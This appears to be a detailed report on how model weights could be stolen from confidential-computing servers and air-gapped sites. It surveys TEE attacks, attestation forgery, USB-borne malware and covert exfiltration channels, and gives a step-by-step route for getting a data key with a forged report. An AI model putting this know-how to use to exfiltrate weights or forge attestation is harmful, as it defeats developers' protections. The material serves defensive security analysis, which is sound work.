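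The tests ran on a Xeon 6736P, a recent Intel server processor. The researchers recovered prompts, not weights, and this limit is probably inherent in the method. Multiplying by a table of weights accesses much the same sequence of memory addresses whatever the weights are, so a record of those addresses contains little information about the weights.

Encryption keys are more exposed if the software handles them carelessly. TDXRay recovered a key from an older type of AES program that uses lookup tables, which well-written encryption software avoids. An earlier attack on TDX, *TDXploit*, needed 8,986 encryptions to recover a key from the same type of program, and it recovered the secrets behind one-time passwords from a single recording.

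Intel and AMD both leave this problem to software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends that developers follow Intel's programming guidelines inside the TEE. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes all the techniques as known behaviour outside the SEV-SNP threat model and advises developers not to let secrets determine which addresses a program uses. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* gives a similar answer to researchers who used features for sharing caches and memory bandwidth. AMD has nonetheless added defences against several specific side channels, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology.

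| Attack | Control the attacker needs | Processors tested | Forged attestation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Eight AMD processors, Zen to Zen 5 | Not shown |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Yes |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Yes |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Altered the stored attestation data |
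| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Yes |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC server processors | Not shown |
| Theft of the root seed | Host administrator rights and its firmware | AMD EPYC 7413 (Zen 3) | Yes, for any firmware version |
| TDXRay | Hypervisor | Intel Xeon 6736P | Not shown |

### GPUs and AI workloads

HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, directly targeted model weights. AMD's memory encryption always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext cannot decrypt a value, but it can see when the value changes and when an earlier one returns. HyperTheft used these patterns to reconstruct working weights for neural networks running in a CPU TEE. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages for a chosen-plaintext attack, in which attackers compare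 encryptions of data they chose with the victim's ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding prevents the host from seeing these patterns.

This method does not work on the H100 because the host cannot read the weights in GPU memory in any form, and identical blocks in the staging buffers produce different ciphertext.

Later experiments tested for leaks between customers who share GPU hardware. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and victim used separate GPUs in the same server, but both GPUs sent data through the same main-memory controller. The attacker's reads took longer when the victim's GPU used many different memory pages.

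An attacker without administrator rights could use these delays to rank a language model's answers by length almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). For models that give short refusals, the attacker could often tell whether the model had refused a request. The attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs, and a production serving system with irregular traffic did not leak measurably. Putting the customers on separate memory controllers reduced the attacker's results to chance.

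In *PAGE404*, published in October, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) describe an attack on GPU isolation. They used NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU, and divided the GPU into partitions with Multi-Instance GPU. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of CPU memory and moves busy regions into GPU memory. The partitions share these counters and the driver that responds to them, so activity in one partition changes the timing in another.

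Nazaraliyev and colleagues could identify programs running in a neighbouring partition and estimate the length of a language model's prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA told them it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that the attack does not require a shared NVLink connection.

Both teams also built covert channels. The channel between separate GPUs carries 20 bits per second, and the faster of the two PAGE404 methods carries about 8,500 with a 1.5% error rate. One terabyte of weights would take about 12,700 years to send over the slower channel and about 30 years over the faster one. A 256-bit key would take 13 seconds and a few hundredths of a second, respectively. A limit on outbound network bandwidth would not stop a key from leaving this way, because the data pass to a neighbouring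 customer inside the server.

Neither team describes using GPU confidential computing, and HyperTheft did not involve a GPU. Of the GPU experiments discussed so far, only Gu and colleagues' study of leaks on the link between processor and GPU used an H100 in confidential mode, and it recovered no weights.

Virtual machines do not share a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode, so an attacker using PAGE404 should have no other virtual machine to observe. The mode may not stop the timing channel between separate GPUs, because encryption hides the data passing through main memory but not the delay this traffic causes. The signal should be weak if the software keeps reusing a small staging buffer, because the channel responds to the number of different pages in use. When one customer has all the GPUs in a server, no other customer can measure the delay, but a hostile host might.

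### How long servers stayed exposed

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait for the manufacturer to prepare a fix before publishing. The dates below are those of AMD's first fix for its newest affected server processors.

| Attack | Report to AMD | First fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 24 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
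| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Mior | – | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Skyfall | – | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 |

For the four attacks with known reporting dates, AMD took roughly two to four months to produce a fix. Another four and a half to six and a half months passed before publication. This gave operators time to update before other attackers could learn the method, provided the fixes reached them.

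AMD sends firmware to server manufacturers, which have to build it into their own updates before an operator can install it. AMD released the first components of the Mior and Skyfall fixes in August, but planned the complete platform firmware for December for Mior and November for Skyfall. Fixes for older processors may also arrive later. AMD released the BreakFAST fix for Zen 4 servers on 15 December 2025, 19 days after the one for Zen 5.

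Getting the fix onto servers can be the slowest step. In late November 2026, Debian's *CVE-2025-29943* page still listed the microcode packages in two releases of the Linux distribution as vulnerable to StackWarp, about 16 months after AMD had released the microcode separately. A server can also get the fix through its motherboard firmware, so a machine running either release is not necessarily exposed.

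AMD's severity scores may add to the delay. AMD (2026) gave the more serious of the two BreakFAST flaws 8.5 out of 10. It gave Fabricked 5.9, StackWarp 4.6 and Staleus 4.0, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights. These low scores are misleading for confidential computing, which is meant to protect a virtual machine from an attacker with those rights. An operator who installs fixes in order of severity could postpone one that stops a hostile host from reading the weights.

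The time between report and fix also understates the exposure, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them. AMD launched the EPYC 9135 in October 2024. Mior worked on this processor before and after the Fabricked fix, and AMD released the first component of its mitigation for Mior in August 2026. If the flaw was present from the launch, even an operator who installed every update immediately had a vulnerable server for 22 months. During that time, an attacker with control of the hypervisor and UEFI could have read the weights and, if the server had no air gap, sent them out over the network.

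Attestation makes it easier to enforce a fix once one exists. The attestation report includes the firmware version, and AMD's advisories list the values a repaired machine should show. A key service can therefore withhold the data key from an outdated server, even if the cloud provider claims to have updated it. On Milan processors, however, an attacker who has stolen the root seed can forge this version number too.

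### Why AMD's record looks worse than Intel's

In these experiments, AMD's protection failed more often and more severely than Intel's. A hostile host could alter AMD virtual machines, decrypt their memory and forge their reports. With TDXRay and TDXploit, it could infer secrets from the activity of Intel virtual machines. The difference is partly due to design. According to the researchers' web page *Staleus* (2026), the Staleus attack does not apply to TDX because Intel does not use a separate co-processor like the PSP as its root of trust.

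Part of it may come from where researchers have looked. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's interconnect too but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is secret and undocumented. AMD had published enough documentation and source code for them to make progress. The web page *BreakFAST* (2026) leaves open whether similar flaws exist on Intel and Arm processors, whose internal networks researchers have not fully studied.

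Intel's TDX has had vulnerabilities too. Google notes that it and Microsoft found several in TDX 1.0 and 1.5 during earlier reviews with Intel. A company that invites such reviews can fix flaws before outsiders publish attacks. The public record therefore supports preferring TDX to an AMD system with similar exposure, but it does not show that TDX would withstand attacks by a state with its own research team.

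AMD's advisories on these flaws mention no attacks on customers, and researchers ran the experiments on equipment they owned or rented. This offers only limited reassurance, because Giersfeld and colleagues describe BreakFAST as hard to detect, and an intelligence service that discovered such a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret. New flaws also continue to appear. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed further problems in SEV-SNP, including one that could let a privileged attacker install older firmware.

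### Whether AI speeds up the discovery of flaws

Reviewers have begun to use language models to look for flaws in confidential computing. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how a team used Google's Gemini to examine the TDX 1.5 firmware. The code suited this approach because it depends on essentially one outside library and the team could easily submit it in sections. Google says conventional analysis tools had produced only limited findings.

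This shows that professionals consider the method worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster they find flaws with it. The number of published attacks is also a poor measure. Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich produced Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, and they learned more about the same interconnect from each attack, so they could have made these discoveries without AI.

Language models probably help most when the source code is public. The interconnect attacks also required long experiments on real servers, where a wrong setting could crash the machine, but attackers can automate some of that work too. Zhang and colleagues found StackWarp with a program that changed undocumented control bits one after another, checked for unexpected results in a virtual machine, and restarted the server after crashes.

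Faster discovery would help defenders only if fixes also reached servers faster. A model can help a manufacturer find and repair a flaw, but server makers still have to test the new firmware, and operators have to restart their machines to install much of it. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it immediately.

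## Laboratory attacks that need hands on the hardware

Manufacturers can block many software attacks on confidential computing with new firmware, but firmware cannot change the circuit that encrypts a server's main memory. Four attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 exploit that circuit. Each requires someone to fit an interposer between the processor and a memory module. A remote attacker cannot do this to the server that runs the model, but can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and try the key on a distant key service.

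### Why large memories cost two guarantees

Intel first built SGX into processors for personal computers, where it encrypted a small area of memory. The cipher used a value that changed with every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. The processor also kept a protected record of these values, so it could detect if someone replaced current data with an older copy. Checking the record takes extra memory accesses, and the record grows with the memory it covers.

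Servers need far more protected memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel weakened the encryption in order to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Server processors from Intel and AMD now compute the ciphertext $C$ from only a key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $m$:

$$C = E_K(a, m)$$

This encryption is **deterministic**, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. It also lacks **freshness**, meaning the processor can decrypt data in memory but cannot verify that they are the latest version.

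Suppose a program uses one memory location to record whether a user is an administrator, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The short codes below stand in for real ciphertext blocks, which are 16 bytes long.

| Step | Value the program writes | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7F3A |
| 2 | 1 | C209 |
| 3 | 0 | 7F3A |

An observer on the memory bus has no key but sees the first ciphertext reappear in step 3. If he knows that new users start without administrator rights, he can tell that this user gained them and then lost them. A saboteur can block the third write. The memory then still holds C209, which the processor correctly decrypts to 1, so the user remains an administrator.

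The observer's method works best on data with few possible values, because he can build a dictionary matching each ciphertext to its value. A 16-byte block of model weights holds eight two-byte numbers, which have far too many combinations to list. HyperTheft reconstructed weights from repeated ciphertext, but those networks ran on a CPU. A large model does its arithmetic on GPUs, where an interposer on the CPU's memory cannot observe it. A thief of weights would therefore use such an interposer mainly to steal keys.

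### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM and WireTap appeared in the autumn of 2025. Both worked on DDR4, the older of the two memory types commonly used in servers.

**Battering RAM** exploits the lack of freshness protection. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. After a similar attack, BadRAM, Intel and AMD made servers check for such duplicates at startup. The interposer behaves normally during this check and begins redirecting addresses afterwards. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP.

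KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, reports that the team extracted sensitive data with a device that cost less than 50 euros. The attacker needs limited physical access to the motherboard. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attacker who also has privileged control of the server's software.

**WireTap** uses a passive interposer, which records traffic without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the second-hand electronics cost under $1,000. With the key, an attacker can run software outside an SGX enclave and make it appear to be running inside a genuine one.

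Neither attack covered the newer DDR5 memory or Intel TDX.

### TEE.fail and the key behind Intel's reports

The WireTap team closed both gaps in October 2025 with TEE.fail. Earlier work had priced the equipment for recording memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on outdated second-hand analysers and parts that a hobbyist can assemble with tweezers and a soldering iron.

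The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Intel enables SGX or TDX only on servers with at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, and the equipment can record only one channel. The researchers therefore changed the operating system to send the data they wanted over that channel.

The main target was an Intel program that runs in an SGX enclave and holds the machine's Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the attestation keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. To sign something, the program chooses a secret one-time number $k$ and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. It processes $k$ a few bits at a time, looking up a precomputed value in a table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number requires 64 lookups. An observer who has a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts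 can see which entry the program used each time and so reconstruct $k$.

Knowing $k$ is enough to calculate the signing key $d$ from one signature:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

Here, $r$ and $s$ are the two halves of the signature, $h$ is the hash of the signed message and $n$ is a public constant. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

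The researchers also made a GPU workload pass NVIDIA's attestation while it ran without any TEE protection. They took a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer, which was not running the workload, and presented it as their own.

The interposer bypassed ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors because that feature has no effect on the memory bus. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code followed the manufacturers' advice not to let secrets determine which addresses a program uses, but following that advice does not hide repeated ciphertext.

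Chuang and colleagues report that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys only from Intel TDX, although a timeline by Unmitigated Risk says it also extracted them from AMD SEV-SNP. Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, whereas AMD's security processor signs its attestation reports. The keys stolen from the AMD machine belonged to a program in the virtual machine. Software attacks can still forge AMD's reports.

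### DDRop and the missing write

Recording traffic lets an attacker steal secrets but not alter memory. DDR5's new command format had blocked the address trick behind Battering RAM, so for about a year nobody had published an active interposer attack on current servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented another method. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write as faulty and suppresses the signal that would report the error, so the old data stay in place, as in the example of the user who remains an administrator.

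The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, excluding labour and development. The device runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator might have noticed. The attacker needs control of the host's software, including the hypervisor and the BIOS, and one short visit to install the device. The rest of the attack can be done through software.

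DDRop affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and the server version of Intel SGX. The most detailed demonstration is on TDX, where trusted firmware manages the page tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The firmware fills a new table with empty entries before using it. DDRop drops those writes, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain and give his virtual machine access to any physical address.

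De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug flag. Afterwards they restored the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation status showed no change.
- They overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine that they controlled. The hardware then signed a valid report in which a machine with a backdoor appeared to be an approved one.

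The debug attack, which would expose the key to the weights, works only in TDX's default mode. The optional cryptographic integrity mode stops one virtual machine from altering another's encrypted data, but an attacker can forge the measurement in both modes because he is altering his own virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Systems | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Corruption and replay of encrypted memory; theft of protected data |
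| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports; theft of a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, plaintext memory and a forged launch measurement |

### Why the manufacturers do not plan a repair

Intel and AMD accept the findings but do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier statement on WireTap and Battering RAM unchanged. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also responded to Battering RAM by urging customers to protect their machines physically. DDRop is also excluded because both companies'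 threat models leave out active tampering with the memory bus.

AMD does sometimes fix physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could let an attacker run code on the security processor, and AMD released firmware against it in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption circuit, so the servers now in data centres will keep that circuit's weakness until their owners replace them.

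Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about how companies sell the technology. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against a cloud provider's administrator, but its threat model excludes a technician at the same provider who opens the server. TEE.fail and DDRop also contradict the promise in NVIDIA's white paper to resist interposers on the CPU's memory. But the manufacturers' technical documents do state that such physical attacks are excluded, so an operator who has read them knows that the building's physical security has to provide this part of the defence.

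### How a stolen key helps a remote attacker

Physical attacks matter in a comparison of defences against remote theft because they can affect more than the server under attack. Remote parties rely on attestation to decide whether to trust a machine. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that an attestation report certifies which code is running but contains no evidence of where the processor is. A key service that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor will therefore also accept one on an attacker's workbench.

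An attacker who has extracted the key from his own server still has to do the following:

1. He needs a copy of the encrypted weights and of the wrapped data key. A stolen login that can read the storage bucket may provide both.
2. He needs the hashes of an approved program. Genuine reports pass through the host on their way to the key service, so an intruder on a host can read the hashes there. Some developers also publish them so that outsiders can check their builds.
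3. He needs a network path to the key service. If it answers only machines inside the developer's network, he has to send his request through one that he has taken over.
4. He forges a report that contains the approved hashes and a public key of his own. A random challenge from the service does not stop him, because he can sign a new report for every challenge.
5. He needs a policy that accepts any genuine chip. The service then encrypts the data key to his public key, and he decrypts the weights at home.

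A policy that also requires a GPU report makes this harder, but TEE.fail showed that an attacker can use a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. The service must therefore verify that the CPU and GPU are in the same server, which two valid signatures do not prove.

An intruder who has only the encrypted weights can decrypt them with a forged attestation report if the policy is permissive enough to accept it. He doesn't need to attack the TEE running the model. He does the physical work on a machine he owns, where he has unlimited time and no guards.

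The risk is greatest when a developer lets customers run a model on their own servers. A customer, or a spy posing as one, then has lawful physical access to an approved machine and a legitimate connection to the key service.

No published attack has stolen model weights this way. The closest demonstrations targeted blockchain services, which often admit any machine with a valid report. On BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Secret Network, another blockchain, shares one master key among the enclaves of all its validators. The team obtained this key by extracting a private key from a single node. Model developers can be much more selective about which machines they admit.

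### Lists of approved devices

The most direct remedy is for the key service to release keys only to processors on an approved list. Each processor has a permanent identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the processor's attestation key to that identifier. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from his own processor can forge everything else in the report, but the certificate still identifies a processor that is not on the list.

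*TEE Anchor* turns this idea into a general scheme. The organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for the chip's identifier, and the verifier checks that the attestation evidence contains the same identifier. The scheme uses the identifier rather than an attestation key because attestation keys change with each security update. In tests with Intel's technologies, the check added about five milliseconds to each verification.

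An AMD report contains the chip's identifier as an ordinary field, and someone with a stolen signing key can write any value there. The service therefore has to compare that field with the identifier in AMD's certificate for the key.

A developer with its own servers can draw up such a list easily. One that rents virtual machines may not know which processor it will get, so it has to rely on the provider to vouch for the machine:

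- AMD can give a registered cloud provider its own signing key for attestation reports. A report signed with it shows which provider's machine produced it. The option covers only SEV-SNP, and AMD designed it for cloud providers.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify the format for SGX and TDX. The standard check only reports the owner's name, so the key service must still decide which owners to trust.

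An allow-list stops an attacker from using his own machine, but neither an identifier nor an owner's name protects the developer's approved machines from attack. A remote attacker who used the software-only methods of Shen and Qin or XCA's *Mior* (2026) on a listed AMD server could forge reports that carry a listed identifier.

### Revocation and proof of location

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose attestation key has been stolen, and a key service that checks for revocations will then reject the chip's reports. But the manufacturer first has to learn of the theft, and an attacker who extracted the key from his own server has no reason to reveal it.

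*TEE Anchor* adds a revocation list run by the organisation itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer when it sells a server or discovers a break-in. Intel's ownership statements have no revocation channel of their own and rely on an expiry date. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, but Intel's software defaults to five years. A server that changed hands in its first year could keep its old owner's endorsement for another four years.

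Rezabek and colleagues try to prove the server's location instead. Their design uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a server started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The verifier checks that the TPM's measurements match those in the TEE's report. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a forged report from his own machine with a genuine TPM record from one of the provider's.

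The team built this for Intel TDX on servers in Google's cloud. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine only at launch. *TEE Anchor* criticises the delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's signature, but this matters little when a model loads. Its more serious objection is that the TPM gives attackers another component to target, and researchers have broken some TPMs without physical access.

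The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group, keeps a shared register that records where each chip is located. The alliance can require members to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition to the register. The process is slow, but a developer with a fixed set of servers would rarely need to repeat it.

All these schemes depend on a guarded building. They can show that a chip belongs to a reputable provider, but they can't rule out that someone there has opened the server. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. That is plausible for the company but less so for a bribed technician. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and legally compelled access. Proving that the servers are in a particular country does little to help a developer who is worried about that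 country's government.

The owner can reduce the delivery risk by resetting the platform's keys when a new server arrives, which Intel supports for SGX. Any key that someone extracted in transit then becomes less useful, although a hidden interposer would remain in place after the reset.

### The same access at an air-gapped site

Physical access is at least as damaging at an air-gapped site. If the servers there have no TEEs, an intruder can read the weights in memory without an interposer. He may be able to copy two terabytes of weights to a portable drive and carry the drive out. Confidential computing would make this harder, because he would have to install a device and also take control of the host's software.

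The air gap prevents an attacker from using a stolen attestation key remotely. He can forge a report on his own server that would pass verification, but he has no connection to send it to a key service behind the gap. He has to reach the site itself, or get code in and stolen data out across its boundary. If the key service is instead online and accepts any genuine chip, he can do the physical part of the attack on one second-hand server.

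A strict allow-list brings a connected system much closer to the air-gapped one on this point, because the attacker again has to compromise a particular machine. But the list is part of the key service's policy, so a remote attacker who can edit that policy can add his own server to the list and no longer needs to forge the chip's identity.

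## Breaches of air gaps and experiments in leaking data across them

An air gap removes the network path, so a remote attacker has to use something else that crosses the boundary, which in most documented cases was a USB drive. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 toolkits it knew of for attacking air-gapped networks, some made 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all were made for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage.

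*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) mentions more than 25 malicious programs that targeted highly secured and air-gapped networks. ESET's count is lower and includes only malware with its own hidden way of communicating across the gap.

### How a USB drive can stand in for a network

An attacker can use a USB drive to breach an air gap remotely. Most of the tool sets that ESET studied work through an ordinary office computer with internet access. The attacker infects that computer, for example with an email attachment, and waits for an employee to plug in a drive that is also used on the isolated network. The malware copies itself to the drive, and the employee carries it across. When the employee brings the drive back with stolen files on it, the office computer sends them to the attacker.

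About half of the tool sets carry data only outwards. Their makers must decide in advance what the malware should look for, because they cannot send it new instructions. The other tool sets work in both directions, but each exchange takes as long as an employee needs to carry the drive there and back.

A rarer group of tools uses no internet-connected computer and apparently relies on a collaborator at the site. Such insiders and hidden hardware implants limit how well either an air gap or confidential computing can protect a system.

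### The recorded cases

| Case | How code got in | Whether data came out | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent.btz, US military | USB drive | Not publicly established | About 14 months to remove |
| Stuxnet, Iran | USB drives, among other routes | Not needed for sabotage | At least a year before its discovery in 2010 |
| GoldenJackal, South Asian embassy in Belarus | USB drive | Probably documents | Seen in August and September 2019, and in July 2021 |
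| GoldenJackal, government body in the EU | Unknown | Files, though perhaps not from isolated machines | May 2022 to March 2024 |
| Infected drives, Japan's army | Counterfeit USB drives | No, according to the defence ministry | March 2024 to February 2025 |
| Operation Highland, unnamed organisation | Through connected parts of its network | Sensitive data | From 2016 or earlier, for nearly a decade |

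The public accounts do not give the volume of stolen data for any of these cases, so they do not establish whether anyone has moved terabytes out of an isolated network.

**agent.btz**, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself), reached classified networks of the US Department of Defense in 2008. ESET notes that some researchers attribute it to the espionage group Turla and that others doubt this. The case shows that an ordinary infected drive could get code into some of the best-funded networks in the world. It is weaker evidence that data can be stolen this way, because the department has not published what the worm took, if anything.

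**Stuxnet** damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. One of its methods exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files to run code from a USB drive without anyone opening it. Stuxnet did not need a way to send data out of the air-gapped network, because it carried its instructions with it and the attackers did not need any data back.

Sabotage across an air gap is therefore easier than theft. An attacker who wanted to delete a model or alter its weights would need only a way in, while one who wanted to steal the weights would also have to get terabytes of data out. Stuxnet proves that a state can sabotage an air-gapped system, but it is not evidence that a state could steal that much data from one.

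### GoldenJackal and its search for small files

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that ESET has not linked to any particular state. Its attack on the South Asian embassy is the best-documented theft attempt of this kind, and ESET reconstructed it as follows:

1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any USB drive that someone plugged in. It probably disguised itself as one of the folders on the drive.
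2. An employee plugged the drive into an isolated computer and opened the false folder. The malware installed itself and wrote a description of the computer to the drive.
3. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent this description to the attackers, whose server could reply with further programs.
4. On the next trip, the isolated computer ran these programs without anyone having to open a file.
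5. Another program on the connected computer collected documents from the drive and uploaded them.

ESET did not find the initial infection or the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. The conclusion that documents left that computer is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because the upload program would otherwise have had little purpose.

The group's upload program looked for office documents and images changed within the past week, but also for certificates and encryption keys. A later tool, from the attack on the EU government body, skipped files larger than 20 megabytes unless their names contained words such as "pass", "login" or "key". Model weights usually come in files of several gigabytes, so this tool would have ignored most of them but taken a file containing their decryption key. An attacker who wanted weights could easily raise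 the size limit, but would then have to hide far more data on each drive.

### Cases reported in 2026

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a North Korean state group. One tool hides commands and stolen files in a fake recycle bin on a USB drive. Another replaces the user's files on the drive with shortcuts of the same name, which start the malware when someone opens them on another computer. Park names no air-gapped victim, so the tools are evidence of what the group can attempt rather than of a successful breach.

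The Japanese case began during earthquake relief work in March 2024, when the army received counterfeit USB drives outside its normal purchasing process. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) reports that six of the eight drives investigators tested carried the same malware, which an American security company had earlier linked to a Chinese group. Staff had plugged the drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. Staff noticed the problem only in February 2025, because one computer was running slowly.

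Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026) explains that the army keeps classified information on a closed network and uses portable drives to bring in outside data. The army had rules for scanning drives, but CyberInsider reports that its security software had excluded these drives from scans and that investigators could not determine why. The defence ministry maintains that the malware was an old type that only copied itself and sent nothing out. If that is correct, the malware entered the network without stealing data, but the incident still shows how long more capable malware might have gone undetected.

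The **Operation Highland** breach affected a protected network segment that was not strictly air-gapped. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the segment as having no direct internet connection but having links to the organisation's other systems. The intruders, whom the security company Sygnia connects to China, first took over internet-facing servers. From a compromised web server, they then opened connections into the segment and ran scripts there to collect data.

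The isolation of the victim's segment depended on every machine between it and the internet. Once the attackers controlled some of those machines, they needed no USB drive to reach the segment, and they stayed for nearly ten years.

### Sending data by radio, light, sound and heat

Researchers have looked for ways to get data out of an isolated computer without using a removable drive. Software can make a computer emit more or less heat, light, sound or radio energy, and a nearby device can read these changes as ones and zeros. All the experiments below assume that the attacker has already put malware on the isolated machine and has a receiver within range.

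Guri's RAMBO attack uses the wires between a processor and its memory, which give off weak radio waves when data pass through them. Malware encodes the data in a pattern of short bursts of memory writes and pauses. Guri tested the attack on three desktop PCs, receiving the signal with an antenna and a software-defined radio, which does most of its signal processing in software. At about 100 bits per second, the data arrived without errors from seven metres away. At 1,000 bits per second, the range fell to three metres, and 2% to 4% of the bits were wrong.

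*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) used a USB port to leak data by changing the charging state of a connected phone or turning a mouse on and off. An app on an Android phone could read the signal from the battery status at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. The mouse signal, read by an observer or camera, reached one bit per second. The method can cause notifications on the computer and visible interruptions, so an attacker would probably wait until nobody was at the computer.

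Light has given one of the highest data rates, with *LED-it-GO* (2017) reporting up to 4,000 bits per second from a hard drive's activity light. At the other extreme, *BitWhisper* (2015) used heat to send up to eight bits an hour between two computers 40 centimetres apart. *DiskFiltration* (2016) cites an experiment by Hanspach and Goetz in which computers used sound at frequencies near the limit of human hearing to exchange 20 bits per second over 19.7 metres.

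The next table compares these results with further rates that Choi and colleagues collected. It uses the same one-terabyte model and 256-bit key as the earlier comparison of channel speeds.

| Signal | Highest reported rate | Distance or receiver | All the weights | The key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 114 million years | 32 hours |
| Charging state of a phone | 0.25 bits per second | Phone plugged into the computer | 1 million years | 17 minutes |
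| Magnetic field of a processor | 5 bits per second | Phone nearby | 51,000 years | 51 seconds |
| Near-ultrasonic sound | 20 bits per second | 19.7 m | 12,700 years | 13 seconds |
| Sound between loudspeakers | 166 bits per second | Speakers or headphones of another computer | 1,500 years | 1.5 seconds |
| Radio waves from memory | 1,000 bits per second | 3 m | 254 years | A quarter of a second |
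| Current in the mains wiring | 1,000 bits per second | Sensor on the power line | 254 years | A quarter of a second |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 63 years | Less than a tenth of a second |

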